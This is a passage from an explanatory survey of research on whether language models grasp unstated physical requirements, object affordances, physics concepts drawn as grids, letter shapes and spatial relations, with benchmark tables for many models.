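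The models usually asked about material first and then shape, and these questions produced useful gains over the first five turns. After that the gain fell to near zero, although the models kept asking. They lost more than half their games, so having already found the answer does not fully explain the low gain. They seem to have run out of questions that would separate the last few candidates. Some human players reported the same trouble and tended to guess from two or three candidates at around turn 10.

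Information gain doesn't measure whether a player is heading towards the right answer. Jiang and colleagues wrote a program that always asked the question expected to narrow the candidates most. It solved 51.2% of the games in an average of 4.6 questions, better than any of the models, but it often ended on a wrong use. Another program, which knew the answer and chose questions to confirm it, solved every game in an average of 2.5 questions.

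Some models didn't use the evidence they had. In one game, the hidden object was a knife and the answer was "pierce through". DeepSeek-V4-Flash had enough information to answer by its third question, but it used all 20 questions before answering correctly. MiniMax-M2.5 had enough by its fifth question and still answered incorrectly.

### Why extra rules hurt the best models

If the models did not know which properties make a use possible, telling them should help. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write rules from existing databases of everyday facts. The rule for "pierce through", for example, accepts any object with a pointed, thin and rigid part, and also allows for tapered metal parts and long metal cylinders. As the table shows, the rules raised the scores of all the small models and lowered those of most of the strong ones.

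The databases are incomplete, and only 67.4% of games had a rule for the correct use. Giving models the rules raised scores by 17.7 points on average in those games and lowered them by 25.0 points in the others. The models chose a use that had a rule about 55% of the time without the rules and about 85% of the time with them. They apparently treated the presence of a rule as a hint that the use was correct, regardless of the rule's content.

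That habit alone would produce a gain whenever the correct use had a rule. Choosing at random among the candidates with rules is right half the time if one wrong candidate also has a rule, and one time in six if five do. The gains did shrink as more wrong candidates had rules, from over 30 points with one to around 10 with five. Some of the improvement probably still came from the content of the rules, but the average gain of 17.7 points overstates how much.

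### Checking for recall

Jiang and colleagues tested whether hiding the name made a difference by turning 295 of the games into ordinary multiple-choice questions that named the object. Scores rose to between 54.6% and 75.6%, far above the same models' scores on those games with the name hidden. The researchers conclude that models can take a shortcut from the name to the use. That is likely, but the name also lets a model use everything it knows about the object's properties, and the model no longer has to think of good questions. Giving a model the full list of properties without the name would separate these effects.

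A model might also work out the object's identity from the answers and then recall its use. The researchers took 200 games that each of four models had solved, showed the model its own questions and answers, and asked it to name the object. The models succeeded between 3.5% (Qwen3-14B) and 9.2% (GPT-5) of the time, so identifying the object can explain only a small share of the wins.

The most direct check changed the properties of the objects in 30 games, for instance by making a bladed tool soft and flexible. This made a different use correct, while the object's normal use stayed on the list as a tempting wrong answer.

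| Model | Original games solved (of 30) | Altered games solved (of 30) | Altered games where it chose the normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 15 | 0 |

If the models had been recalling what such objects are normally for, they should have chosen the normal use often, but even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which chose it most, did so in only five games. This counts against simple recall, at least within the game. The solved columns are much less informative, since GPT-5's apparent drop from 13 games to 9 could easily be luck.

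## Do language models notice physical requirements that nobody states?

The players in *Affordance 20Q* knew they had to find out about an object's properties. People asking for everyday advice rarely say that such properties matter. They leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, and a useful answer may depend on it.

### The car wash question

The best-known example spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a Mastodon post whose author had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking.

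In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich repeated the test through Opper, a service that gives access to many companies' models. In a single run, 11 models chose driving. Over ten later runs, five models chose it every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models), 15 chose it some of the time and 33 never did. Some models gave the right answer for reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving in the single run because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the person should walk.

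As a human baseline, the data company Rapidata asked 10,000 people to choose between the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Wunderlich reports that 48 of the 53 models did worse, but according to the published scores it was 46, because the other seven were right at least eight times out of ten.

Surprisingly, more than a quarter of people chose walking. Some may have tapped a button without thinking, but a person could also take the question to mean "is it worth starting the engine for 50 metres?", or assume that the car is already at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a commenter who called the example "stupid and unclear". Ambiguity doesn't explain the models' answers very well, though, because their reasons were mostly about the short distance, fuel and the environment rather than where the car was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted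 that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

### Changing the distance

A single question can't show why a model gets it wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore changed the distance and watched how seven open models responded. They placed the marker "Final:" where the answer would begin and compared the log-probabilities of the two possible next words:

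s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The researchers calculated it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for washing a car and for getting coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the need to bring the car as decisive, its car wash score would be negative at every distance. If that need were only one influence among several, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit lower.

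| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee | Score at 10 m, car wash | First distance favouring driving, coffee | First distance favouring driving, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
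| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The need to have the car at the car wash shifted the models' preference for walking over driving, but that preference still changed with distance. In every model, the curves of preference against distance had nearly the same shape with and without this requirement, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 134 times the probability of "drive" (log-odds of 4.9), even for washing the car. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its relative probability of walking also fell as the distance grew. It answered correctly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

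Six of the curves are wrong because they start on the wrong side of zero, not because they fall. A person might also be surer about driving to a car wash 100 kilometres away, since the car has to be there and the distance is too far to walk. The method gives models no room to reason, and its results don't always match what a model writes. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six phrasings of the car wash question here, but chose it in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, which used a shorter distance and asked for a reason.

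### Five kinds of hidden requirement

Li and colleagues then wrote a 500-prompt test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), to see how far the problem extends. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated requirement decides the answer while a cue such as a short distance or a low price suggests the wrong one. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times and were right 84.2% of the time on average.

| Requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
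|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object has to be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability: the method must be able to do the job | One person can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope: the place must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Procedure: a step or time window must be met | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

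Presence was the hardest kind of requirement for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1% on it, Claude Opus 4.6 80.6%, GPT-5.4 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. Some of the difficulty may come from the misleading cue, because the presence prompts always used a short distance or a saving of time, never a low price, and short distances were the hardest cue overall. On 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest to 84.3% with the weakest.

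### Taking the requirement away

A model could do well on these prompts without noticing any requirement. If it always recommended the more cautious action, such as driving, it would get every car wash question right. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine, would test for this.

HOB included such versions, but the rewriting changed too many other details, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs qualified as minimal pairs. Grading was also a problem because the AI model that marked the answers could see the hidden requirement. In a separate check, Li and colleagues removed the requirement from questions and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. When the grading instructions still mentioned the requirement, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong.

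The third test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs. The two versions in each pair differ by one small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, which removes the need for help with carrying. Five people rated each version, and a pair stayed in the test only if at least four of them agreed on the action and the edit reversed their choice. In July 2026, ten models chose between two labelled actions, seven times for each version.

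Let pA be how often a model chooses the action that the requirement demands when the requirement applies, and pR how often it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the requirement. The model's selectivity is

S = pA − pR

A perfectly selective model scores 1. A model that ignores the edit scores 0, even if it gets every question right in the original version. Its accuracy is pA on the original version and 1 − pR on the edited one, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is

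(pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

An ordinary benchmark contains only questions where the requirement applies, so it reports pA. The difference between that figure and the balanced one is

pA − (1 + pA − pR) / 2 = (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2

Here pR is the rate at which the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and 1 − pA is the rate at which it misses a requirement that is there. One-sided accuracy therefore overstates performance whenever a model makes the first error more often than the second. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, which gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91, so a one-sided test would overstate its performance by 0.09.

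| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | pA, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 0.96 |
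| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.28 |

One-sided accuracy (pA) overstated the performance of all ten models and ranked them differently than balanced accuracy did. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on pA but fourth on balanced accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second.

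Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective. The comparison slightly favors the raters, because their own agreement determined which pairs went into the test. The 95% confidence intervals of the top four models include the raters' value of 0.867, so only the other six were clearly behind.

The two kinds of error also affect the person asking differently. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. For advice, a low pA is therefore usually worse than a high pR, but both pA and pR are needed to tell whether a model's answer depends on the requirement.

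Presence again stood out, with a pA of 0.73 pooled over the ten models, compared with at least 0.92 for each of the other kinds. pR was between 0.19 and 0.28 for every kind. In one pair, the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The set has only 16 presence pairs, so the figures for individual models are rough.

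### Errands that can't be done

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied what they call salience bias, in which prominent details such as numbers lead a model to calculate an answer and overlook conditions that the task depends on. Each of their 1,145 questions asks for help with a plan that can't work. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel, which the sand would run straight through. The question gives the distance, walking speed and price per trip, and asks how many trips to make.

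The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined the task 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight models were below 30%. Models also did worse on questions containing more numbers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because they deliberately kept the wordings that had fooled strong models. The marking was also strict, since a reply that pointed out the problem immediately but still did the calculation counted as a failure, even though it would have warned the user. The study has no human baseline.

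DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, scored only 14.4% here. Choosing between two listed actions is apparently much easier for the model than telling a user that the whole plan is impossible.

To test whether the models lacked the knowledge, Wu and colleagues took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but carried on regardless, and asked about the fact alone, without the errand. The models answered correctly 90% to 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the errand framing suppresses knowledge that the models have. This is convincing for the cases they retested, but in those cases the models had already shown that they knew the fact. They did not retest the replies that never raised an objection, which made up 29% to 60% of answers, depending on the model.

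### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Several researchers have tried to fix these failures by adding instructions. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with STAR, a job interview coaching framework that asks for the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then put the same instructions into the prompt of a working interview coaching product and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

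| Instructions added to the car wash question | Model | Chose driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user, including where the car was parked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 |
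| STAR inside the coach's prompt of over 60 lines, first user profile | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, second user profile | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

Telling the model that the car was in the driveway helped much less than making it state its goal. The model described the task as getting the car to the destination in all 17 correct STAR replies, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

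STAR lost most of its effect inside the long prompt. Jo attributes this to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR, identified that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. This fits Jo's explanation, but it is only one reply, and the two prompts differed in much more than the order of answer and reasoning. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 on the question alone, so the newer model might have scored 100 out of 100 without STAR.

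Wu and colleagues found that telling GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task was possible raised its score from 25.9% to 57.4%. This gain may overstate how well the instruction works, because every question had a hidden requirement that made the plan impossible, and a model that rejected every plan would have scored 100%.

Li and colleagues used the CORE-100 pairs to test three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity. DeepSeek R1's score rose by 0.04 when it was told to break the goal into steps, the instruction closest to STAR. Listing conditions lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04, although it had raised the model's score on the 500-prompt test by 9 points. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable was worse still.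 Its pR rose by 0.31 while its pA hardly changed, so it was answering as if the requirement always applied.

### Missing grounding or misjudged cues?

People who think that models lack grounding can point to the presence results. Models most often miss the requirement that something be present, yet anyone who pictures walking to the car wash also pictures arriving without a car. Some replies suggest that the model had lost track of where things were. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was at home. Stating the car's location fixed only 6 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 20 answers, so the model apparently had trouble using the fact as well as thinking of it.

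The alternative is that models know about the requirement but give it too little weight against a cue like "50 metres". In the distance test, the purpose of washing a car moved all seven models toward the right answer, but in six of them the shift was too small to overcome the preference for walking short distances. STAR supplied no new facts about cars and still took Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 17 correct answers. On the other kinds of requirement, the models in CORE-100 rarely missed one that applied, and their main error was to apply one that no longer did. A model that knew nothing about a couch's weight would be unlikely to get the couch right and then be too cautious about the lamp.

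Training on images does not explain the differences between models either. DeepSeek R1 is a text-only model, but its selectivity was about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and well above that of GPT-5.4, all of which are multimodal.

Misjudged cues therefore explain most of the failures better. Presence is the exception, because the tests can't separate the difficulty of tracking where an object is from the influence of a short distance. People may learn which fact should decide a question partly by running errands and getting them wrong. If so, the models' misjudgement would itself result from missing experience, and comparing prompts would not reveal this.

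### A question that everyone has now read

The original question is no longer a good test. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky said in the IBM article that models had already learned it, along with another viral puzzle about a cup that has a sealed top and an open bottom because it is upside down. On Opper's site, Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited the "AI car wash test" and the models that had passed it in explaining its answer.

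GPT-5.4's answer to the car wash question varies with the wording. It chose driving when Opper used the original question, but the blogger chorrocks reports in *The Carwash Test* that it recommended walking 100 feet to a car wash, even in extended thinking mode. On the presence pairs in CORE-100, it chose the necessary action 47% of the time.

Newer models do better on a light rewording of the question that keeps the car wash, the 50 metres and the two options. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose driving and explained that the car had to be at the car wash. Claude Fable 5 called the question "a classic trick question", so recall may have helped. Each model's answer came from a single session.

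CORE-100 includes none of those four models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones. A better check would use new presence pairs, such as asking whether to walk or drive 200 metres to have an armchair reupholstered, and whether to walk or drive there to choose the fabric.

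## Can language models recognise a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form?

A reworded car wash question still uses words that appear many times in a model's training text. Another way to limit recall is to keep the concept and change its form, for example by drawing gravity as coloured squares on a grid or asking what a letter looks like on its side. People usually still recognise the concept. A model that can only repeat text about gravity should define it well but fail to recognise the drawing.

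### Turning the compass

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether text-only models could extend a few examples to the rest of a set of concepts. They wrote small grids of zeros with a single 1, whose position stood for a direction. After examples of north, east and northeast, the model had to name directions it had not been shown, such as south or west. For colours, the prompt paired names with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue (red is 255, 0, 0). Most of the examples came from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red, and the model was tested on colours from other regions.

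The web has many colour tables, so a model could have memorised the codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore also tested rotated and scrambled versions of each space as controls. The table shows how these controls might work for the compass.

| Word | True position of the 1 | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | top | right | bottom |
| east | right | bottom | left |
| south | bottom | left | right |
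| west | left | top | top |

Suppose the prompt gives only north and east. In the rotated version, a model can work out that south is on the left, because south is the opposite of north. If an arrow v stands for a direction and −v for its opposite, any rotation R keeps opposites opposite:

R(−v) = −R(v)

In the scrambled version, the same inference wrongly puts south at the top. Knowing how directions relate therefore helps only when the space keeps its structure, and a memorised table of positions helps in neither version. If a model succeeded with rotation but failed with scrambling, that would show it was using the relations between the words.

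GPT-3 showed this pattern. For concepts missing from the prompt, the table gives the percentage of cases in which its first answer was right and, in brackets, the percentage in which at least one of its three answers was right.

| | True | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28 (64) | 27 (65) | 13 (21) |
| Compass directions | 30 (60) | 29 (61) | 8 (9) |
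| Colours | 23 (34) | 21 (36) | 11 (13) |

Four smaller GPT-2 models did little better than guessing on directions. GPT-3's scores were also modest, with a wrong first answer at least 70% of the time. The marking was lenient too, as "red" counted as right for "deep tuscan red". But the same marking applied to the scrambled version, where scores fell. That drop also counts against the idea that GPT-3 merely avoided words already in the prompt, because doing so should work just as well in a scrambled space.

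*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain equal success in the rotated colour space. *The Vector Grounding Problem* likewise takes the result as a sign that a model can learn from text how colours relate to one another. A later section covers attempts to find such structure in models' internal activations.

The examples in the prompt supplied the first connections for GPT-3's words, so the result doesn't show that the words were connected to anything before the test. The result fits Harnad's zebra example, in which a learner who has a few grounded words can ground others through their relations to those words. Patel and Pavlick suggest that text-only training could make later grounding easy in this way. They also point out that their method covers only concepts that can be written as text, and an RGB code for red is still a description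 of red.

### Invented languages

Another test is whether a model can apply a rule it has never seen in use. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described fictional languages to models without giving any examples. The languages combined features that are rare or absent in real ones, so following common word patterns would often produce the wrong output. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one of the five model set-ups, which included GPT-4o and a Llama base model, and most rules were followed by most of them. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

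This is evidence that models can use a description of something new, but the rules concern language, not physical things. A closer test of grounding would use an invented kind of object. For example, a model could be told that a "blick" is a teacup knitted from wool, then asked what happens when someone fills a blick with tea. To answer correctly, it would have to apply what it has learned about wool.

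### Physics drawn on a grid

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) introduces PHYSICO, a benchmark that tests the same physical concepts in words and in drawings. The title refers to "stochastic parrot", a well-known phrase for a system that repeats words by correlation without understanding them. PHYSICO covers 52 concepts from high school physics, including gravity, reflection, buoyancy and inertia.

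The leading models did well on the verbal tasks. Given a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name blanked out and four options, GPT-3.5 chose correctly 97.3% of the time and GPT-4 95.0%. Human graders found no factual errors in either model's own descriptions of the concepts. GPT-4's descriptions also covered 90% of the properties and examples used in the later grid drawings, and it gave most of the rest when asked for more.

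In the grid tasks, the model sees three pairs of grids, each showing a situation before and after a change, and picks the concept they illustrate from four options. A pair for reflection might show a diagonal line of coloured cells that turns back at a wall. The "core" drawings for gravity include an apple falling from a tree and the curved path of a thrown object. A second, "associative" set reuses abstract puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test by the AI researcher François Chollet in which solvers infer a rule from example grids. Annotators chose the puzzles that reminded them of a physical concept.

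| | Form of the grids | Core (%) | Associative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Images | 89.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | Images | 45.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Images | 43.2 | 36.8 |
| o1 | Images | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| o3-mini | Numbers | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | Numbers | 31.3 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Numbers | 29.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Numbers | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| Guessing | – | 25.0 | 25.0 |

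GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini trailed people by 41 to 47 points. GPT-3.5, which had matched GPT-4 on the definitions, scored at about chance on the grids. The associative set is a less reliable measure because its concepts are the ones an annotator happened to associate with each puzzle. On a subset, people marked about 10% of items as having no suitable option.

DeepSeek-R1 was best on the associative set but close to chance on the core set. The researchers found that it tended to look for an exact rule that would turn each first grid into the second, which works for ARC puzzles but not for loose drawings of an apple falling. Its low core score may therefore come partly from misunderstanding the task, and the researchers think a better prompt might help.

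### Unfamiliar concepts or unreadable grids?

The models may understand gravity but be unable to read the drawings. A text-only model receives a grid as a long row of tokens. In a grid ten cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are ten numbers apart in that row, so the row doesn't directly show that an apple is falling. GPT-4o's results give this explanation some support, since its score on the same core drawings rose from 31.3% to 45.2% when it received images instead of numbers.

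The PHYSICO researchers ran several checks. They asked GPT-4o to name the objects in 60 pairs of grids, with their colours, shapes and positions, and to say what had changed. Annotators judged it right 86.7% of the time. If that is the chance of reading one pair correctly, and errors are independent, GPT-4o would read all three pairs in a question correctly about 65% of the time (0.867³). Suppose it then answered those questions as well as people do and guessed on the others. It would score

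0.65 × 89.5% + 0.35 × 25% ≈ 67%

Its actual score was 45.2%, so misreading can explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

Practice with the format didn't help either. Nine worked examples from other concepts lowered GPT-4's score on a development set from 41.3% to 32.8%. Having GPT-4o describe the grids before answering left its score about the same, and having it describe the concepts first lowered it from 52.3% to 46.0%. The researchers also trained Mistral and Llama 3 models on grid data, including the original ARC puzzles, and both stayed near chance. This training result is weak evidence, because the models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters and a larger one might have learned more from the same data.

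Models can also define a concept but fail to apply it in tasks without grids. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then supplied a word that didn't rhyme.

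These results make it harder to attribute PHYSICO's gap to the format alone. A lack of grounding also becomes a less likely explanation, since nobody needs to see or touch anything to apply a rhyme scheme or find a Nash equilibrium. Models of that generation seem to have had general difficulty applying concepts they could define.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Newer models do much better on some grid puzzles, but a model may produce a correct grid without using the intended concept. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles about ideas such as "above and below" and "inside and outside". Solvers had to produce the final grid and state the rule. When the grids were given as numbers, o3 got 77.1% right, compared with 73% for people who saw images.

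Some of the models' rules depended on the numbers that encoded colours. In one puzzle, where the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary. When o3 could run Python code, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is a little too low because 19% of people's rules could not be classified. Leaving those out raises it to about 9%.

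With images, o3 tended to make the opposite error. Even with Python, it produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time, so it could often recognise the concept and then fail to draw the result. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found a similar pattern on ARC puzzles. When models applied the rules in text, rules they had inferred from images led to better answers than rules they had inferred from text, by 3.2% on average.

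Beger and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on otherwise identical puzzles in which symbols such as "?" and "&" replaced the ten digits. Its score on the first ARC set fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers suggest that the model had adapted to the usual digits in training. Symbols may also split into tokens less regularly than digits do, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a score on number grids depends partly on the notation.

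### Melting ice and burning candles

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) is the closest 2026 equivalent of PHYSICO. Its 200 puzzles turn familiar things into grid transformations. In one, teal cells are ice, red cells are hot water and blue cells are cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the resulting cold water fills as many cells as the ice and hot water did. The solver has to draw the outcome, which is harder than choosing from PHYSICO's four options.

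Each model had 12 attempts at each puzzle, half with the grids given as numbers and half as images, and one success counted as solving it. Each person had one attempt.

| | Exactly right (%) | Minor slips allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2 | 43.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| People, average | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 93.5 | 96.0 |

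GPT-5.2 was about 10 points behind the average person on exact answers, but this understates the gap because the model had 12 attempts. At least six people tried each puzzle, and 93.5% of the puzzles were solved by at least two of them. The researchers left the models' reasoning settings at their defaults, which may have held some models back. One author marked all the answers.

Recognising the concept behind a grid puzzle seems to help models solve it. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro always named a suitable analogy and got 67% right, while GPT-5.2 never did and got none right. But a solver can sometimes find the pattern without the analogy. The puzzle based on Kepler's second law, for instance, only requires noticing that an area stays the same size.

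Some failures came from considering too few possibilities. The researchers combined Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in a system that proposes several analogies, writes code for each and checks the code against the examples. It solved 9 of 17 puzzles chosen mostly for their difficulty. So the gap on drawn concepts had narrowed but not closed by the time of GPT-5.2, and stronger models have come out since.

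### What a letter looks like

Letters are also familiar, but they reach a language model in an unusual form, as tokens that don't show their shapes. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, open with the example of a model that described "H" perfectly but then said that folding it along its horizontal axis would not give a symmetrical shape. Their main benchmark, H-Test, gave models 50 examples and asked them to sort phrases into two groups without stating the rule, which might be that one group ends in "ly" or contains a stray capital. People scored 100%. Six text-only models averaged between 45% and 60%, where chance is 50%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus reached about 75%.

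Lee and Lim blamed a lack of sensory experience. Tokenisation is at least as good an explanation, since a model that receives "eagerly" as one token has no direct access to its last two letters. Training on images didn't reliably help, as one open model trained this way scored only 55%. A separate set of questions did test shapes, such as what "Z" looks like after a quarter turn (an "N"), and most models of the time scored close to chance.

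The best models have since overtaken people on a harder version. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) extended a psychology experiment in which people combine shapes in their heads. In one item, the task is to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a J to the bottom, which makes an umbrella. Of the 60 items, 48 were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers to those. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the finished shape.

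| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| People | 2.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

The conditions somewhat favoured the models, because people heard the instructions and could not draw, while a reasoning model can write out each step. Reasoning accounted for much of GPT-5's score, but o3's rating fell from 3.13 to 2.77 when it generated pictures along the way. All the open models, including the text-only DeepSeek-R1, did worse than people, but Qwen 3 did not do significantly worse than a version trained on images.

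Psychologists had thought that people could solve this task only by picturing the shapes. One of the 100 participants reported having no mental images and got the fifth-highest score. If a person can solve the task without a mental picture, a model's success is weak evidence that it has one, and its failure is weak evidence that it lacks something only the senses provide.

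## Do language models understand where things are?

The letter puzzles involved one shape at a time, but everyday talk about space usually involves several things and the people looking at them. It draws on at least four abilities. If a friend explains over the phone how to find the fuse box in her house, you have to understand single relations ("the box is behind the coats"), combine several of them into a layout, plan a route through it, and work out what "on my left" means when she is facing the other way. Models score very differently on these four abilities, so a single score for spatial reasoning isn't very informative.

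### From one relation to ten

Recent large models rarely make mistakes when a question depends on only one stated spatial relation. StepGame, a 2022 test, generates stories about objects named by letters and asks where one object is relative to another. With nine possible answers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) found that GPT-5.1 got 99% of the one-step questions right and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B got 93%. The much lower scores on *EWoK*'s spatial relations came from older open models.

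Longer questions require the model to combine relations. Suppose B is right of A, C is above B, and D is to the upper left of C. On squared paper, these are moves of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), which add up to

(1, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2)

So D is directly above A, although no sentence mentions both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of steps. In the rows marked "grid", the model first listed the relations in the story, a Python program then placed the objects on a grid, and the model answered from the relevant part of the grid.

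| | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, story | 99 | 92 | 79 | 58 |
| GPT-5.1, grid | 92 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B, story | 94 | 78 | 65 | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B, grid | 92 | 90 | 86 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, story | 93 | 62 | 36 | 27 |
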